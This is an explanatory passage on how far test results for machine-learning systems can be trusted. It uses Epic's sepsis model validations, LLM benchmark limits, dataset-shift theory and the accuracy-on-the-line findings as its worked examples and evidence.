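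A system can be 95% accurate overall while one user in twenty gets answers that are right only 70% of the time:

0.05 × 70% + 0.95 × 96.3% ≈ 95%.

The average puts surprisingly little constraint on a small group. If the overall accuracy is A and a subgroup makes up a share w of the users, the subgroup's accuracy can be as low as

(A − (1 − w)) / w,

or zero where this is negative. With A = 95%, a subgroup of 20% must have an accuracy of at least 75%. A subgroup of 5% has no guarantee whatsoever, because the system could fail every one of its members and still reach 95% by being right for everyone else. A requirement that is meant to protect dialysis patients therefore has to mention them, and someone has to measure the result for them separately.

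### How many cases are enough

Measuring subgroups separately leaves few cases for each measurement. The hospital requires a sensitivity of at least 80%, and its alarm caught 85% of the test cases. The fewer cases there were, the weaker the evidence that the alarm meets the requirement. The 95% intervals below use the exact binomial method. Each interval's lower end is the true sensitivity at which a result this good or better would occur 2.5% of the time, and its upper end is the true sensitivity at which a result this bad or worse would occur 2.5% of the time.

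| Cases caught | Measured sensitivity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 34 of 40 | 85% | 70.2% to 94.3% |
| 85 of 100 | 85% | 76.5% to 91.4% |
| 340 of 400 | 85% | 81.1% to 88.4% |

Only the test with 400 cases supports the claim that the requirement is met. With 40 cases, the true sensitivity could easily be 75%. Even 100 cases are too few, although getting that many means testing 1,000 patients, since one patient in ten is a case. At a measured sensitivity of 85%, the lower end of the interval reaches 80% at about 260 cases. If the hospital wants the same assurance for dialysis patients, who account for two cases per 1,000 patients, it has to go through the records of about 130,000 patients.

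Requirements on rare failures need even more data. Suppose a system has worked n times in a row without failing. If its true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of such a run is (1 − p)ⁿ. A failure rate is hard to reconcile with the result if it makes this chance smaller than 5%, and the borderline rate satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p. This gives the rule of three:

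p ≈ 3 / n.

After 300 trials without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 1%. To support a limit of one failure in 10,000 uses, the tester needs 30,000 trials without a failure. If one of n trials fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, so the tester needs 47,000 trials. These figures hold only if the trials are independent and resemble the operating conditions.

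### Eight years of the Epic Sepsis Model

Most of these problems occurred with one widely used hospital alarm for sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Early treatment saves lives, but the first signs are vague. In 2018, Epic Systems, a large US supplier of electronic health records, released a model that repeatedly scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100. Epic had developed it on 405,000 patient encounters and reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. Hundreds of hospitals installed it.

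*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, which had supplied none of Epic's training data, and found an AUC of 0.63. With alerts at a score of 6 or more, the model flagged 18% of all stays with a precision of 12%, but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis (67%).

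Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic replied that the researchers had tested a hypothetical set-up with a low threshold and without the tuning that should come first. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms, but the model would have missed even more cases than the 67% it did miss, and the AUC would have stayed at 0.63. The threshold was also within the range that Epic recommended, and the hospital's own committee had chosen it.

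Epic also pointed to the study's finding that the model had flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time. This is the best argument for the alarm. The model flagged 38 stays for every one of these patients.

Epic and the researchers had also defined sepsis differently. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained that Epic had taken its sepsis labels from billing codes and dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened. The researchers used criteria closer to those of US health agencies. Singh thought Epic's definition was imprecise and not the one that matters to patients, but he did not think Epic had miscalculated.

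### Predictions that came after the doctor

A model that predicts when clinicians will intervene can do well by watching the clinicians. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested for this on 77,582 stays at the same hospital. In 85% of the sepsis cases, doctors had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis. The researchers scored the model three times and moved the cut-off earlier each time:

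| Predictions counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the first sign of treatment as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Before doctors acted, the model ranked patients barely better than guessing. Some decline is natural, because a patient's record holds less information early on, but the AUC fell most, to 0.53, when the researchers discarded only the predictions made after an order for a blood culture, a test that doctors order when they suspect an infection. The researchers suspect that the model's input data encode the clinicians' own suspicions, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors* (2024). The hospital alarm's requirement is to warn a nurse about a patient, and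 a warning about a patient whom the doctor is already treating does not help to meet it.

### How bad was the first version?

The figure of 0.63 came from one hospital. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled the published tests of the first version and found an AUC of 0.65 (95% interval 0.61 to 0.70). The whole interval is below the range that Epic had reported.

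The 922,754 patients behind the pooled figure come from only three studies. Two of these are from the University of Michigan and cover overlapping periods, so many of the same stays are probably counted twice. The third study supplied the other nine hospitals, where the AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. According to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions. One possible reason is that sepsis is harder to distinguish from a very sick patient's other problems.

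Other studies found that the model performed better. Cull and colleagues (2023), who identified sepsis by diagnosis codes, found an AUC of 0.83. This fits Singh's explanation that much of the disagreement comes from how sepsis is defined. A later comparison at four health systems found AUCs between 0.65 and 0.84 for the model's first version, so at some sites it performed as Epic had advertised. A buyer in 2018 could not have known from Epic's figures whether the model would do so at its own hospital.

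### The second version

Epic began work on a new model in February 2021 and released it in August 2022, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (2022). Epic also adopted the international consensus definition of sepsis, known as Sepsis-3. The new version is a more flexible type of model that hospitals can retrain on their own patients' data.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems, all of which had tuned the model to their own records. To compare them, they set the threshold at each one so that the model caught 60% of cases:

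| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Precision | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Share of encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |

The second version performed better than the first at every site, but its performance still varied widely between sites, and which site did best depends on the measure. MetroHealth has the highest AUC but lower precision than Oregon, because sepsis is much rarer among MetroHealth's patients. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases.

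The 60% also leaves out some patients. In the first hour, the model gives no reliable score until a blood count result is available, so the researchers excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria within that hour without such a result. At Michigan these were 30.1% of all sepsis cases. The exclusion follows Epic's instructions and is reasonable for measuring how good the scores are. But the alarm did not warn anyone about these patients, and counting them as missed gives a sensitivity at Michigan of about 42%.

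Doctors could also see the alerts during the study, and the alerts may have prompted them to order the tests that define a sepsis case. Wong, Currey and colleagues consider this bias possible but limited, because the share of patients with sepsis did not change after the hospitals installed the new version.

The definition of sepsis is also still disputed. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the second version of the model on 198,494 encounters at the Mass General Brigham hospitals near Boston, without showing clinicians its scores. They compared the same predictions against three established definitions. The AUC was 0.94 under the definition that Medicare uses to judge hospitals, 0.89 under Sepsis-3, and 0.85 under the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's surveillance definition. The number of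 patients with sepsis ranged from 2,366 to 5,832, depending on the definition. The model would therefore meet a requirement for an AUC of at least 0.90 only under the Medicare definition, and the requirement might not specify which definition to use.

The AUC of 0.89 averages over many easy comparisons, because about two-thirds of the encounters were emergency patients who went home, and hardly any of them had sepsis. Among patients whom the emergency department admitted to the hospital, one in ten had sepsis and the AUC was 0.75.

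The second version seems to depend less on what doctors have already done. At the four health systems, its AUC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90, when the researchers ignored predictions made after clinicians had acted. Dutta and colleagues also report no significant loss, and their results support this when the cutoff is an order for blood cultures or antibiotics. But when they counted only predictions made before the first order for lactate, another blood test doctors use when they suspect sepsis, the AUC under Sepsis-3 dropped from 0.89 to 0.75.

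### One score per patient or one per alert

The model produces a new score every 15 minutes, but most studies use only each patient's highest score. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) compared this method with testing the individual predictions. They used the model's second version, without local tuning, on 31,951 hospital stays in the Tufts Medicine system. Scored once per patient, the model had an AUC of 0.86 and a precision of 14.5%. When they tested hour by hour how well it predicted sepsis within the next eight hours, the average AUC was 0.62 and the precision 4%, or 24 false alerts for every true one.

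The researchers argue that the usual method overstates the model's performance. Their version used the highest score in the eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis, and the highest score of the whole stay for everyone else. False alerts earlier in a septic patient's stay were therefore not counted. They add that the hourly method also has weaknesses, because its result depends on the chosen time window. Wong, Currey and colleagues also scored individual predictions, though in a different way and with tuned models, and found AUCs between 0.75 and 0.85 over a 12-hour window, so the figure of 0.62 is probably a low estimate. But for a nurse who has to answer each alert, the relevant measure is precision per alert, which was 5% or less in both studies at windows of up to 12 hours.

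When the meta-analysis appeared, an Epic spokesperson told TechTarget (*Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*) that it mostly covered first-generation models. The spokesperson added that the current sepsis model can be adapted to each hospital and had passed an independent test at four health systems. This reply is fair but incomplete, because as of August 2025 more than 100 organisations were still using the first version, while 95 had moved to the second.

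An alarm with poor test figures can still be useful. MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, ran a randomised trial in its emergency department. Patients whose clinicians could see the Epic alerts got antibiotics sooner and spent more days alive and out of hospital. Such a trial measures the outcomes the hospital ultimately wants, but it tests the alarm together with the staff's response, so another hospital that installs only the software may not see the same benefit.

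### A model that transferred well

Duke University built a sepsis model, Sepsis Watch, from one North Carolina hospital's records from 2014 and 2015. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, applied it to 205,005 encounters from 2020 and 2021 at four emergency departments of Summa Health in Ohio. The AUC ranged from 0.906 to 0.960. According to the study's preprint, *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch*, it had been 0.882 and 0.943 in two earlier tests by the model's developers. The model performed about as well in Ohio as in those tests, despite the new state, the smaller kind of hospital and the pandemic.

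This shows that a model can keep working after a large change of conditions without retraining. But we can't conclude that Sepsis Watch is better than Epic's model, because nobody has tested the two on the same patients. Sepsis Watch also had an easier task, since it covered only emergency departments and the first 36 hours. Dutta and colleagues found that Epic's second version also did better in emergency departments (0.90) than on wards (0.82) or in intensive care (0.76). The Sepsis Watch study was retrospective, and several of its authors worked at Duke, which developed the model, or at a company called Cohere Med.

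The AUCs also don't show a large difference between the four sites, which the preprint reports. With the threshold at each site set to give a precision of 20%, the model caught 76% of cases at the largest emergency department but only 27% at a small standalone one, which had the highest AUC of the four. A hospital with a requirement on sensitivity and precision would have mistaken the worst site for the best if it had looked only at the AUC.

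### Good scores on the wrong task

The same mismatch arises when people choose a language model by its benchmark scores. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks into a single index of capability. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra leads Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on this index by 166 to 164. On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 leads by 167 to 164, so a software company that relied on the overall index would have chosen the weaker model for its purpose.

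The individual benchmarks may also be faulty. Epoch AI reviewed eight of them in October 2026 and graded one as verified and three as flawed, but lacked the information to judge the other four (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026).

To get closer to actual use, Epoch AI gave models tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standard it applies to its staff. In the first round, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65%, which matches their near-tie on the index. According to *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), such results can differ from benchmark scores because benchmark designers favour tasks that are easy to grade, developers sometimes train their models for the benchmark, and real work requires a model to gather the context for itself.

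A month later, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including the two at the top of the index. All six fell short of the staff standard.

The October round had only 11 tasks, so scoring 50 points higher on one task raises a model's average by 4.5 points. The averages are therefore rough, and they cover only one research organisation's work. An employer with different work would have to test the models on its own tasks to find out which one meets its requirements.

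## What do test results prove about conditions that were not tested?

A hospital that is about to install a machine-learning alarm has no outcomes yet for next year's patients. It has to rely on results from earlier patients or other hospitals, which by themselves prove nothing about the new patients. According to *Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment* (2019), nobody can guarantee accuracy in a new domain without further assumptions, but well-chosen assumptions can make useful guarantees possible. These are assumptions that something specific stays the same when the conditions change.

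### Three kinds of shift

Let x be a patient's record and y the outcome, case or non-case. As before, P is the distribution behind the test data and Q the distribution in use. There are two ways to split the probability of a record and an outcome occurring together:

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x) = P(y) × P(x | y).

P(x) describes which records occur, and P(y | x) gives the risk that goes with each record. P(y) is the case rate, and P(x | y) describes what the records of cases and non-cases look like. Researchers name the kinds of shift after the part that changes:

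| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Which records occur | The risk that goes with each record | The alarm moves to a hospital with older patients, but patients with identical records run the same risk in both hospitals |
| Label shift, or prior probability shift | The case rate | What the records of cases and of non-cases look like | In a mild flu season half as many patients deteriorate, but those who do show the usual signs |
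| Concept shift | The relation between records and outcomes | Sometimes the mix of records or the case rate | A new drug helps patients with very low blood pressure, so a reading that used to signal danger no longer does |

Label shift normally also changes the risk associated with each record. If half as many patients have a disease, but those who have it get a fever as often as before, a patient with a fever is less likely to have the disease.

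Knowing what causes what can help in choosing between covariate shift and label shift. Souza, dos Reis and colleagues (2020), in *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data*, give the example of a disease that causes symptoms. When the disease becomes rarer, its symptoms may well stay the same in the people who have it, and this combination is label shift.

Researchers use inconsistent names for types of dataset shift. In *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023) found label shift under half a dozen other names, including "target shift" and "global drift". Souza and colleagues note that researchers who work on data streams commonly call any change in the data "concept drift".

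The definitions also conflict. *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (Tasche, 2022) summarises a popular taxonomy by Moreno-Torres and colleagues, in which concept shift requires that either the mix of records or the case rate stay the same, and any other combination counts as "other shift". Souza and colleagues include those combinations in concept shift. They also dispute the view, which they attribute to Moreno-Torres and colleagues, that such combinations are rare. A badly calibrated sensor could, for instance, raise every reading by two units, which would change both the mix of records and the risk that goes with each record, so their broader definition seems more useful.

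### When cases become rarer

Suppose that the share of cases among the hospital's patients falls from 10% to 5%, and that this is pure label shift. Sensitivity is calculated from cases only and specificity from non-cases only, so both stay at 85%. For every 2,000 patients, the results are now:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 85 | 15 | 100 |
| Non-cases | 285 | 1,615 | 1,900 |
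| Total | 370 | 1,630 | 2,000 |

Only 85 of the 370 alerts are now correct, so precision has fallen from 39% to 23%. The alarm therefore fails the hospital's 30% requirement, although it has not changed and performs as well as before on each kind of patient. The overall error rate is still 15% and the AUC is unchanged, so neither would reveal the problem. The formula for precision shows that the alarm meets the requirement only while at least 7.0% of patients are cases.

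The hospital could raise the threshold to reduce false alarms, but the alarm would then miss more cases. To meet both requirements at a case rate of 5%, the alarm needs a specificity of at least 90.2% when its sensitivity is 80%. Whether it can reach that depends on how the scores of cases and non-cases are distributed. If both follow normal curves of equal width, the alarm's specificity at 80% sensitivity is 89.1% and its precision is about 28%, so no threshold meets both requirements.

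Some models give each patient a probability instead of a bare flag, and label shift makes these probabilities too high or too low. Heiser, Allikivi and Kull (2021), in *Shift Happens*, describe the standard repair, which follows from Bayes' theorem. Multiply the old probability of each outcome by the ratio of its new rate to its old rate, then rescale the results so that they add up to 1. For a patient whose old risk was 30%:

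- case: 0.30 × (0.05 / 0.10) = 0.150
- non-case: 0.70 × (0.95 / 0.90) = 0.739
- new risk: 0.150 / (0.150 + 0.739) ≈ 17%.

This makes the probabilities right again if the old ones were right, but the model ranks the patients in the same order as before.

### Finding the new case rate without new labels

The repair requires the new case rate, which the hospital may not know. It can't simply count the flags, because the alarm flags 18.5% of patients when only 5% are cases. But it can work backwards from the test results. The table that sets flags against outcomes, which developers call a confusion matrix, supplies the sensitivity and specificity. If π is the new case rate, then

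share flagged = sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π),

and solving for π gives

π = (share flagged − (1 − specificity)) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1) = (0.185 − 0.15) / 0.70 = 0.05.

The hospital has recovered the case rate without labelling a single new patient. González and colleagues call this method adjusted classify and count.

Dividing by 0.70 magnifies any error in the share flagged. With 1,000 new patients, the 95% interval for the case rate runs from about 1.6% to 8.4%, so the hospital could not tell whether the rate had fallen below the critical 7.0%. With 10,000 patients, the interval narrows to about 3.9% to 6.1%. Both intervals are calculated as if the sensitivity and specificity were known exactly, which a test with 100 cases does not justify. A weaker alarm has a smaller divisor, which magnifies the error more. An alarm no better than guessing has a divisor of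 zero, so the case rate cannot be estimated this way.

The method also assumes that the change in the data is label shift. González and colleagues tested six ways of estimating a case rate, including this one, on data they had altered to produce different kinds of shift. None of the six was robust to every kind.

### Reweighting the old test results

Under covariate shift, the hospital can reuse its old test patients by giving more weight to those who resemble the new ones. The weight of a record x is

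w(x) = q(x) / p(x),

where p(x) is how common the record is in the test data and q(x) how common it is in use. The risk in use is then a weighted average over the test distribution:

R_Q(f) = Σ q(x) × loss at x = Σ p(x) × w(x) × loss at x.

The "loss at x" is the average loss over patients with record x. It is the same under P and Q because the risk for patients with that record has not changed.

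Suppose that 200 of 1,000 test patients are over 80. The alarm is wrong for 27% of them and 12% of the others, so its overall error rate is 15%. At a second hospital, 60% of patients are over 80. To match that proportion, each older test patient gets a weight of 0.6 / 0.2 = 3, and each younger one a weight of 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5. The predicted error rate there is 0.6 × 27% + 0.4 × 12% = 21%.

This estimate is less certain than one from 1,000 patients of the second hospital, because 200 people now count for most of the result. The effective sample size measures the loss:

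n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw².

Here the weights sum to 1,000 and their squares to 200 × 9 + 800 × 0.25 = 2,000, so the effective sample size is 1,000,000 / 2,000 = 500. If only ten of the 1,000 test patients had been over 80, each of those ten would have a weight of 60, and the effective sample size would be about 28. If none had been over 80, the weight would require a division by zero, and no reweighting could provide information about patients of that age. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (Tasche, 2023) states the necessary condition that every combination of record and outcome that can occur in use must also be possible in the original data.

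Real records contain hundreds of measurements rather than a single age group, so p(x) and q(x) can't be read from a table. A common solution is to train a second model to distinguish old records from new ones. If it is trained on equal numbers of each and gives a record a probability c of being new, that record's weight is c / (1 − c). This works only if the two groups overlap. A network like the one Zech and colleagues trained to recognise an X-ray's hospital would tell the groups apart so well that nearly every weight would be close to zero, and a few unusual images would determine the estimate.

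Reweighting patients by their full records is also harder to simplify than the label-shift correction. Flagged patients at the second hospital may be cases less often than flagged patients in the test, even if the risk that goes with each full record is unchanged. The flagged group includes patients at moderate and very high risk, so precision falls if a larger share of the second hospital's flagged patients are at moderate risk. Tasche's 2022 paper proves more generally that covariate shift can hold for the full record but fail for a summary of it, whereas label shift that holds for the full record also holds for any summary.

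### A bound on the error in new conditions

Perhaps the hospital could do without an exact estimate if it knew how bad the error could get. The best-known result of this kind is by Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. Let H be the family of models from which the developers choose, and h any model in it. Write ε_P(h) for its error rate under the old conditions and ε_Q(h) for its error rate under the new ones. Then

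ε_Q(h) ≤ ε_P(h) + ½ d(P, Q) + λ.

The old error rate, ε_P(h), comes from an ordinary test.

The distance d(P, Q) measures the difference between old and new patients by how often pairs of models in H disagree on each group. Half of d is the largest difference between the two disagreement rates over all pairs. If the pair with the largest difference disagrees on 10% of old patients and 18% of new ones, ½ d is 8 percentage points. The hospital can estimate d from both groups' records without knowing the outcomes.

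The last term, λ, is the lowest value of ε_P + ε_Q that any single model in H can achieve. It is small only if one model can do well under both the old and the new conditions.

To prove the bound, let h* be the model that achieves λ. On the new patients, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree, so its error rate is at most h*'s error rate plus their disagreement rate. Their disagreement rate is at most ½ d higher on new patients than on old ones. On old patients, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate is at most the sum of their error rates. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

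With an old error of 15% and a half-distance of 8 points, the alarm's error on the new patients is at most 23% + λ. But λ includes the error of h* on those patients, which nobody can calculate without the right answers. The limit is 26% if λ is 3% and 73% if λ is 50%, and the records look the same in both cases.

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, show how badly a model can fail when λ is unknown. They place the old inputs between 0 and 1 at the odd multiples of a tiny number, and the new inputs at the even multiples. Every old input has the label 0 and every new one the label 1. The two sets are almost indistinguishable, because any interval contains nearly the same share of each. Covariate shift holds, since no input's label has changed. Yet the best model for the old data is wrong about almost all the new data.

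Nobody expects patients to behave like this, but the example exposes a weakness in the covariate shift assumption. Observed outcomes can hardly ever contradict the assumption that identical records carry identical risks, because two patients almost never have identical records. It also implies nothing about records that are merely similar. The paper also constructs pairs of tasks that a developer cannot tell apart without new labels. Reweighting the training data helps greatly in one task of each pair and does great damage in the other.

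Even the measurable part of the bound is too loose for most practical use. In its full form, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues add a term for estimating d from a limited number of records:

4 × √((2v × ln(2m) + ln(2/δ)) / m),

where m is the number of unlabelled records from each group, 1 − δ is the confidence level and v is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the family of models is. For a simple linear rule on nine measurements, v is 10. With 10,000 records from each hospital and 95% confidence, this term alone is 0.57, or 57 percentage points. A large neural network is far more flexible than that. The bound also limits the overall error rate, which isn't what the hospital's requirements are about. When cases became rarer, the error rate stayed at 15% and the alarm still failed.

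### What unlabelled records cannot settle

Suppose the hospital notices that the alarm now flags 18.5% of patients instead of 22%, and that it has no outcomes for them yet. At least three explanations fit:

| Explanation | Case rate | Sensitivity | Precision | Requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label shift: there are fewer cases, and they look the same as before | 5% | 85% | 23% | Precision fails |
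| Covariate shift: fewer patients have worrying records, and each record carries the same risk as before | 8.7% | 82% | 39% | Both met |
| Concept shift: many cases no longer show the signs that the alarm relies on | 10% | 50% | 27% | Both fail |

In the covariate shift row, 39% of flagged patients and 1.9% of unflagged patients are cases, the same as in the test. In the concept shift row, specificity is still 85%. The hospital sees the same number of flags in each situation, but it should be less concerned in one and switch off or retrain the alarm in another.

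Looking at the full records instead of the flags helps only a little. Under label shift, the new records must be a mixture of the old cases' and old non-cases' records in some proportion, so a pattern that no such mixture can produce rules out label shift. But covariate shift and concept shift are both compatible with any new mix of records. Tasche (2023) states that, under the paper's assumptions, label shift and covariate shift cannot be told apart from such data alone. Choosing between them requires knowledge of the hospital, for instance that a mild flu season has begun.

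A few labelled records are more useful here than many unlabelled ones. A nurse could establish the outcomes of 100 randomly chosen flagged patients. About 23 would be cases if the explanation is label shift, and about 39 if it is covariate shift, a difference that chance would seldom produce. To detect the loss of sensitivity under concept shift, the hospital must also check unflagged patients, and it needs more of them because missed cases are rare.

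Researchers have nevertheless built methods that estimate accuracy from unlabelled data, and some work well on many data sets. *ALSA* (2025) reports a method whose estimates stayed within 10 percentage points of the true accuracy on every data set in its main comparison, while each rival method was off by more than that at least once. The paper also states that no method can be right under all conditions. For the hospital, an error of even 5 percentage points would be enough to confuse a sensitivity of 85% with one of 80%.

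Such methods can be better at ranking models by accuracy than at estimating how accurate each one is. One method estimates accuracy from how often separately trained models agree, and its theoretical justification requires the models' confidence to match their real accuracy. *ODP-Bench* (2025) found that this condition failed badly on RxRx1, a set of microscope images, but the method still ranked models there almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of 0.979.

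Similarity to the training data is a weaker guide to how accurate a model will be on new inputs. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) compared 50 models on radar images and measured the share of images that each model's internal representation placed close to its training data. The correlation between this share and accuracy was statistically significant on only one of the data sets, where it was modest (0.30 to 0.36).

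### Accuracy in old and new conditions often rises together

In theory, almost any relation is possible between a model's accuracy under old conditions and its accuracy under new ones, but experiments have found a surprisingly regular one. Many of these experiments use WILDS, a public collection of data sets with real changes of conditions. In one data set, models classify land use in satellite images, first from 2002 to 2013 and then from 2016 to 2018. In another, they identify animals in photos from automatic cameras at new locations.

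Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models of many types and plotted each model's accuracy under new conditions against its accuracy under the old ones. They used a scale that stretches the region near 0% and 100%. On that scale, the models often fell close to a straight line:

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) ≈ a × Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) + b,

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve. For the satellite images, the line explained 98.4% of the variation between models (R² = 0.984). For a new version of the ImageNet test, it explained 99.6%. More training data or different settings usually moved a model along the line and not away from it.

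This helps more with ranking models than with checking a requirement, as the rebuilt ImageNet test suggested. If a = 1 and b = −0.5, for example, a model with an old accuracy of 85% has a new accuracy of 70%, and one with 95% has 87%. The second model is still better, but neither meets a requirement of 90%. Finding a and b for a new hospital also requires labelled data from its patients.

The regularity also seemed to reduce the need for special training methods. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared nine algorithms on seven data sets that each combine several sources. Carefully implemented ordinary training did as well as the best methods designed for new conditions.

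Miller and colleagues offer a partial explanation. They prove, in a simple mathematical setting, that a line appears when the conditions change in a random direction unrelated to the models, but it can disappear if an adversary picks the direction to hurt particular models. A shortcut may create a similar problem without an adversary. For example, if a model has learned to recognise a hospital's X-ray equipment, replacing that equipment changes something the model relies on.

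### Where the line breaks

Miller and colleagues found a serious exception in WILDS. In its Camelyon17 dataset, models have to detect tumours in images of breast cancer tissue from a hospital that supplied no training data. Models with 95% accuracy at the old hospitals had anywhere from about 50% accuracy, no better than guessing, to 95% at the new one. Pretraining on ImageNet did not tighten the relation between the two accuracies. Training on artificially varied images reduced the spread but did not remove it.

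Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found some real data sets on which models with higher accuracy under the old conditions did worse under the new ones. On such data, a developer who keeps only the model with the highest accuracy under the old conditions will discard the models that would have worked best under the new ones. Label errors may be another source of exceptions to the positive correlation between old and new accuracy. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2025) examine this possibility in *Accuracy on the wrong line*.

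The choice of benchmarks may explain why such results looked rare. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* describes a model that learns to recognise cows by the grass around them. If the cows in the new photos also stand on grass, the shortcut keeps working and the test can't reveal it. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, derived conditions under which a change in the data exposes a model's reliance on shortcuts, and showed that the line disappears under those conditions. Most of the leading data sets they examined still showed the line, which suggests that those data sets are poor tests of whether a model can withstand the failure of its shortcuts. Salaudeen and colleagues recommend looking for naturally occurring events, such as a pandemic, that break old associations.

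Average accuracy on new data can hide a large subset on which models that did better on the old data do worse. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,800 models trained on chest X-rays from four collections to decide whether an image shows any abnormality, then tested on a fifth. Across all 71,433 new images, the correlation between old and new accuracy was 0.86. The researchers then searched for a subset of the new images on which this correlation was as low as possible, and found one of 55,000 images where it was −0.60. Models that were more accurate on the old collections tended to be less accurate on these images, which made up more than three-quarters of the new data, but they were so much more accurate on the rest that they still tended to do better overall.

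A search through 71,433 images could turn up a negative correlation by chance, so the researchers chose the images with one group of models and measured the correlation on another. The correlation remained negative when the two groups had entirely different architectures, though its strength changed. It stayed positive in random subsets and was almost zero for the images that models most often got wrong, so difficult images alone don't explain the effect. The patients in the selected subsets also had traits in common: models that improved overall did worse on patients with certain conditions of the lining of the lungs or an enlarged central chest area.

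The largest subset with a clear negative correlation made up about 40% of the images from one hospital in Camelyon17, but only 6% of a set of drawings and photos of common objects. The search requires labels for the new images as well as hundreds or thousands of trained models, so a hospital could not use it to find out in advance which of its patients are at risk.

The same study also tested models trained on images and text together, with no training on these particular tasks. Their correlations stayed positive, at 0.94 for the chest X-ray subset and at least 0.62 elsewhere. The researchers warn against reading this as a sign that newer models have overcome the problem. Both the old and the new images may be unfamiliar to such a model, or both may have been in its pretraining data, since many of the data sets are public. In either case, the test no longer compares familiar conditions with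 unfamiliar ones.

*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) reports a related problem in choosing between versions of one model. It tracked a model's perplexity during training, a measure that is low when the model gives the right answer a high probability. Under familiar conditions, lower perplexity went with better performance (its correlation with the F1 score was −0.94). But under unfamiliar conditions, the version with the highest accuracy had one of the worst perplexities.

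Methods for removing shortcuts face the same difficulty, because developers still have to use validation data to choose the methods' settings. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) found that the corrected models scored considerably higher on validation data than on test data. With only two validation examples that contradict the shortcut, a model can get both right by luck and be selected. On one set of celebrity photos, the setting with the best validation score did not perform best on the test data.

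## How quickly do models get worse when the world changes around them?

Researchers measure how a model's performance changes over time by training it on old records, leaving it unchanged and testing it on records from later years. The results depend heavily on what changed in between.

A hospital's data changes suddenly if it replaces all its blood-pressure monitors in one weekend, gradually if its patients are a little older every year, and seasonally if more of them have flu in winter. A sudden change can immediately make a test result worthless, whereas a gradual one slowly reduces the margin by which a model meets its requirement. A seasonal change reverses, so an alarm that fails in January may work again in April without any repair. *dashi* (Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues, 2026) describes software that shows these patterns by plotting each month as a point and placing months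 with similar data close together. A gradual change appears as a slow drift, a sudden one as a jump, and a seasonal one as a path that returns to the same area every year.

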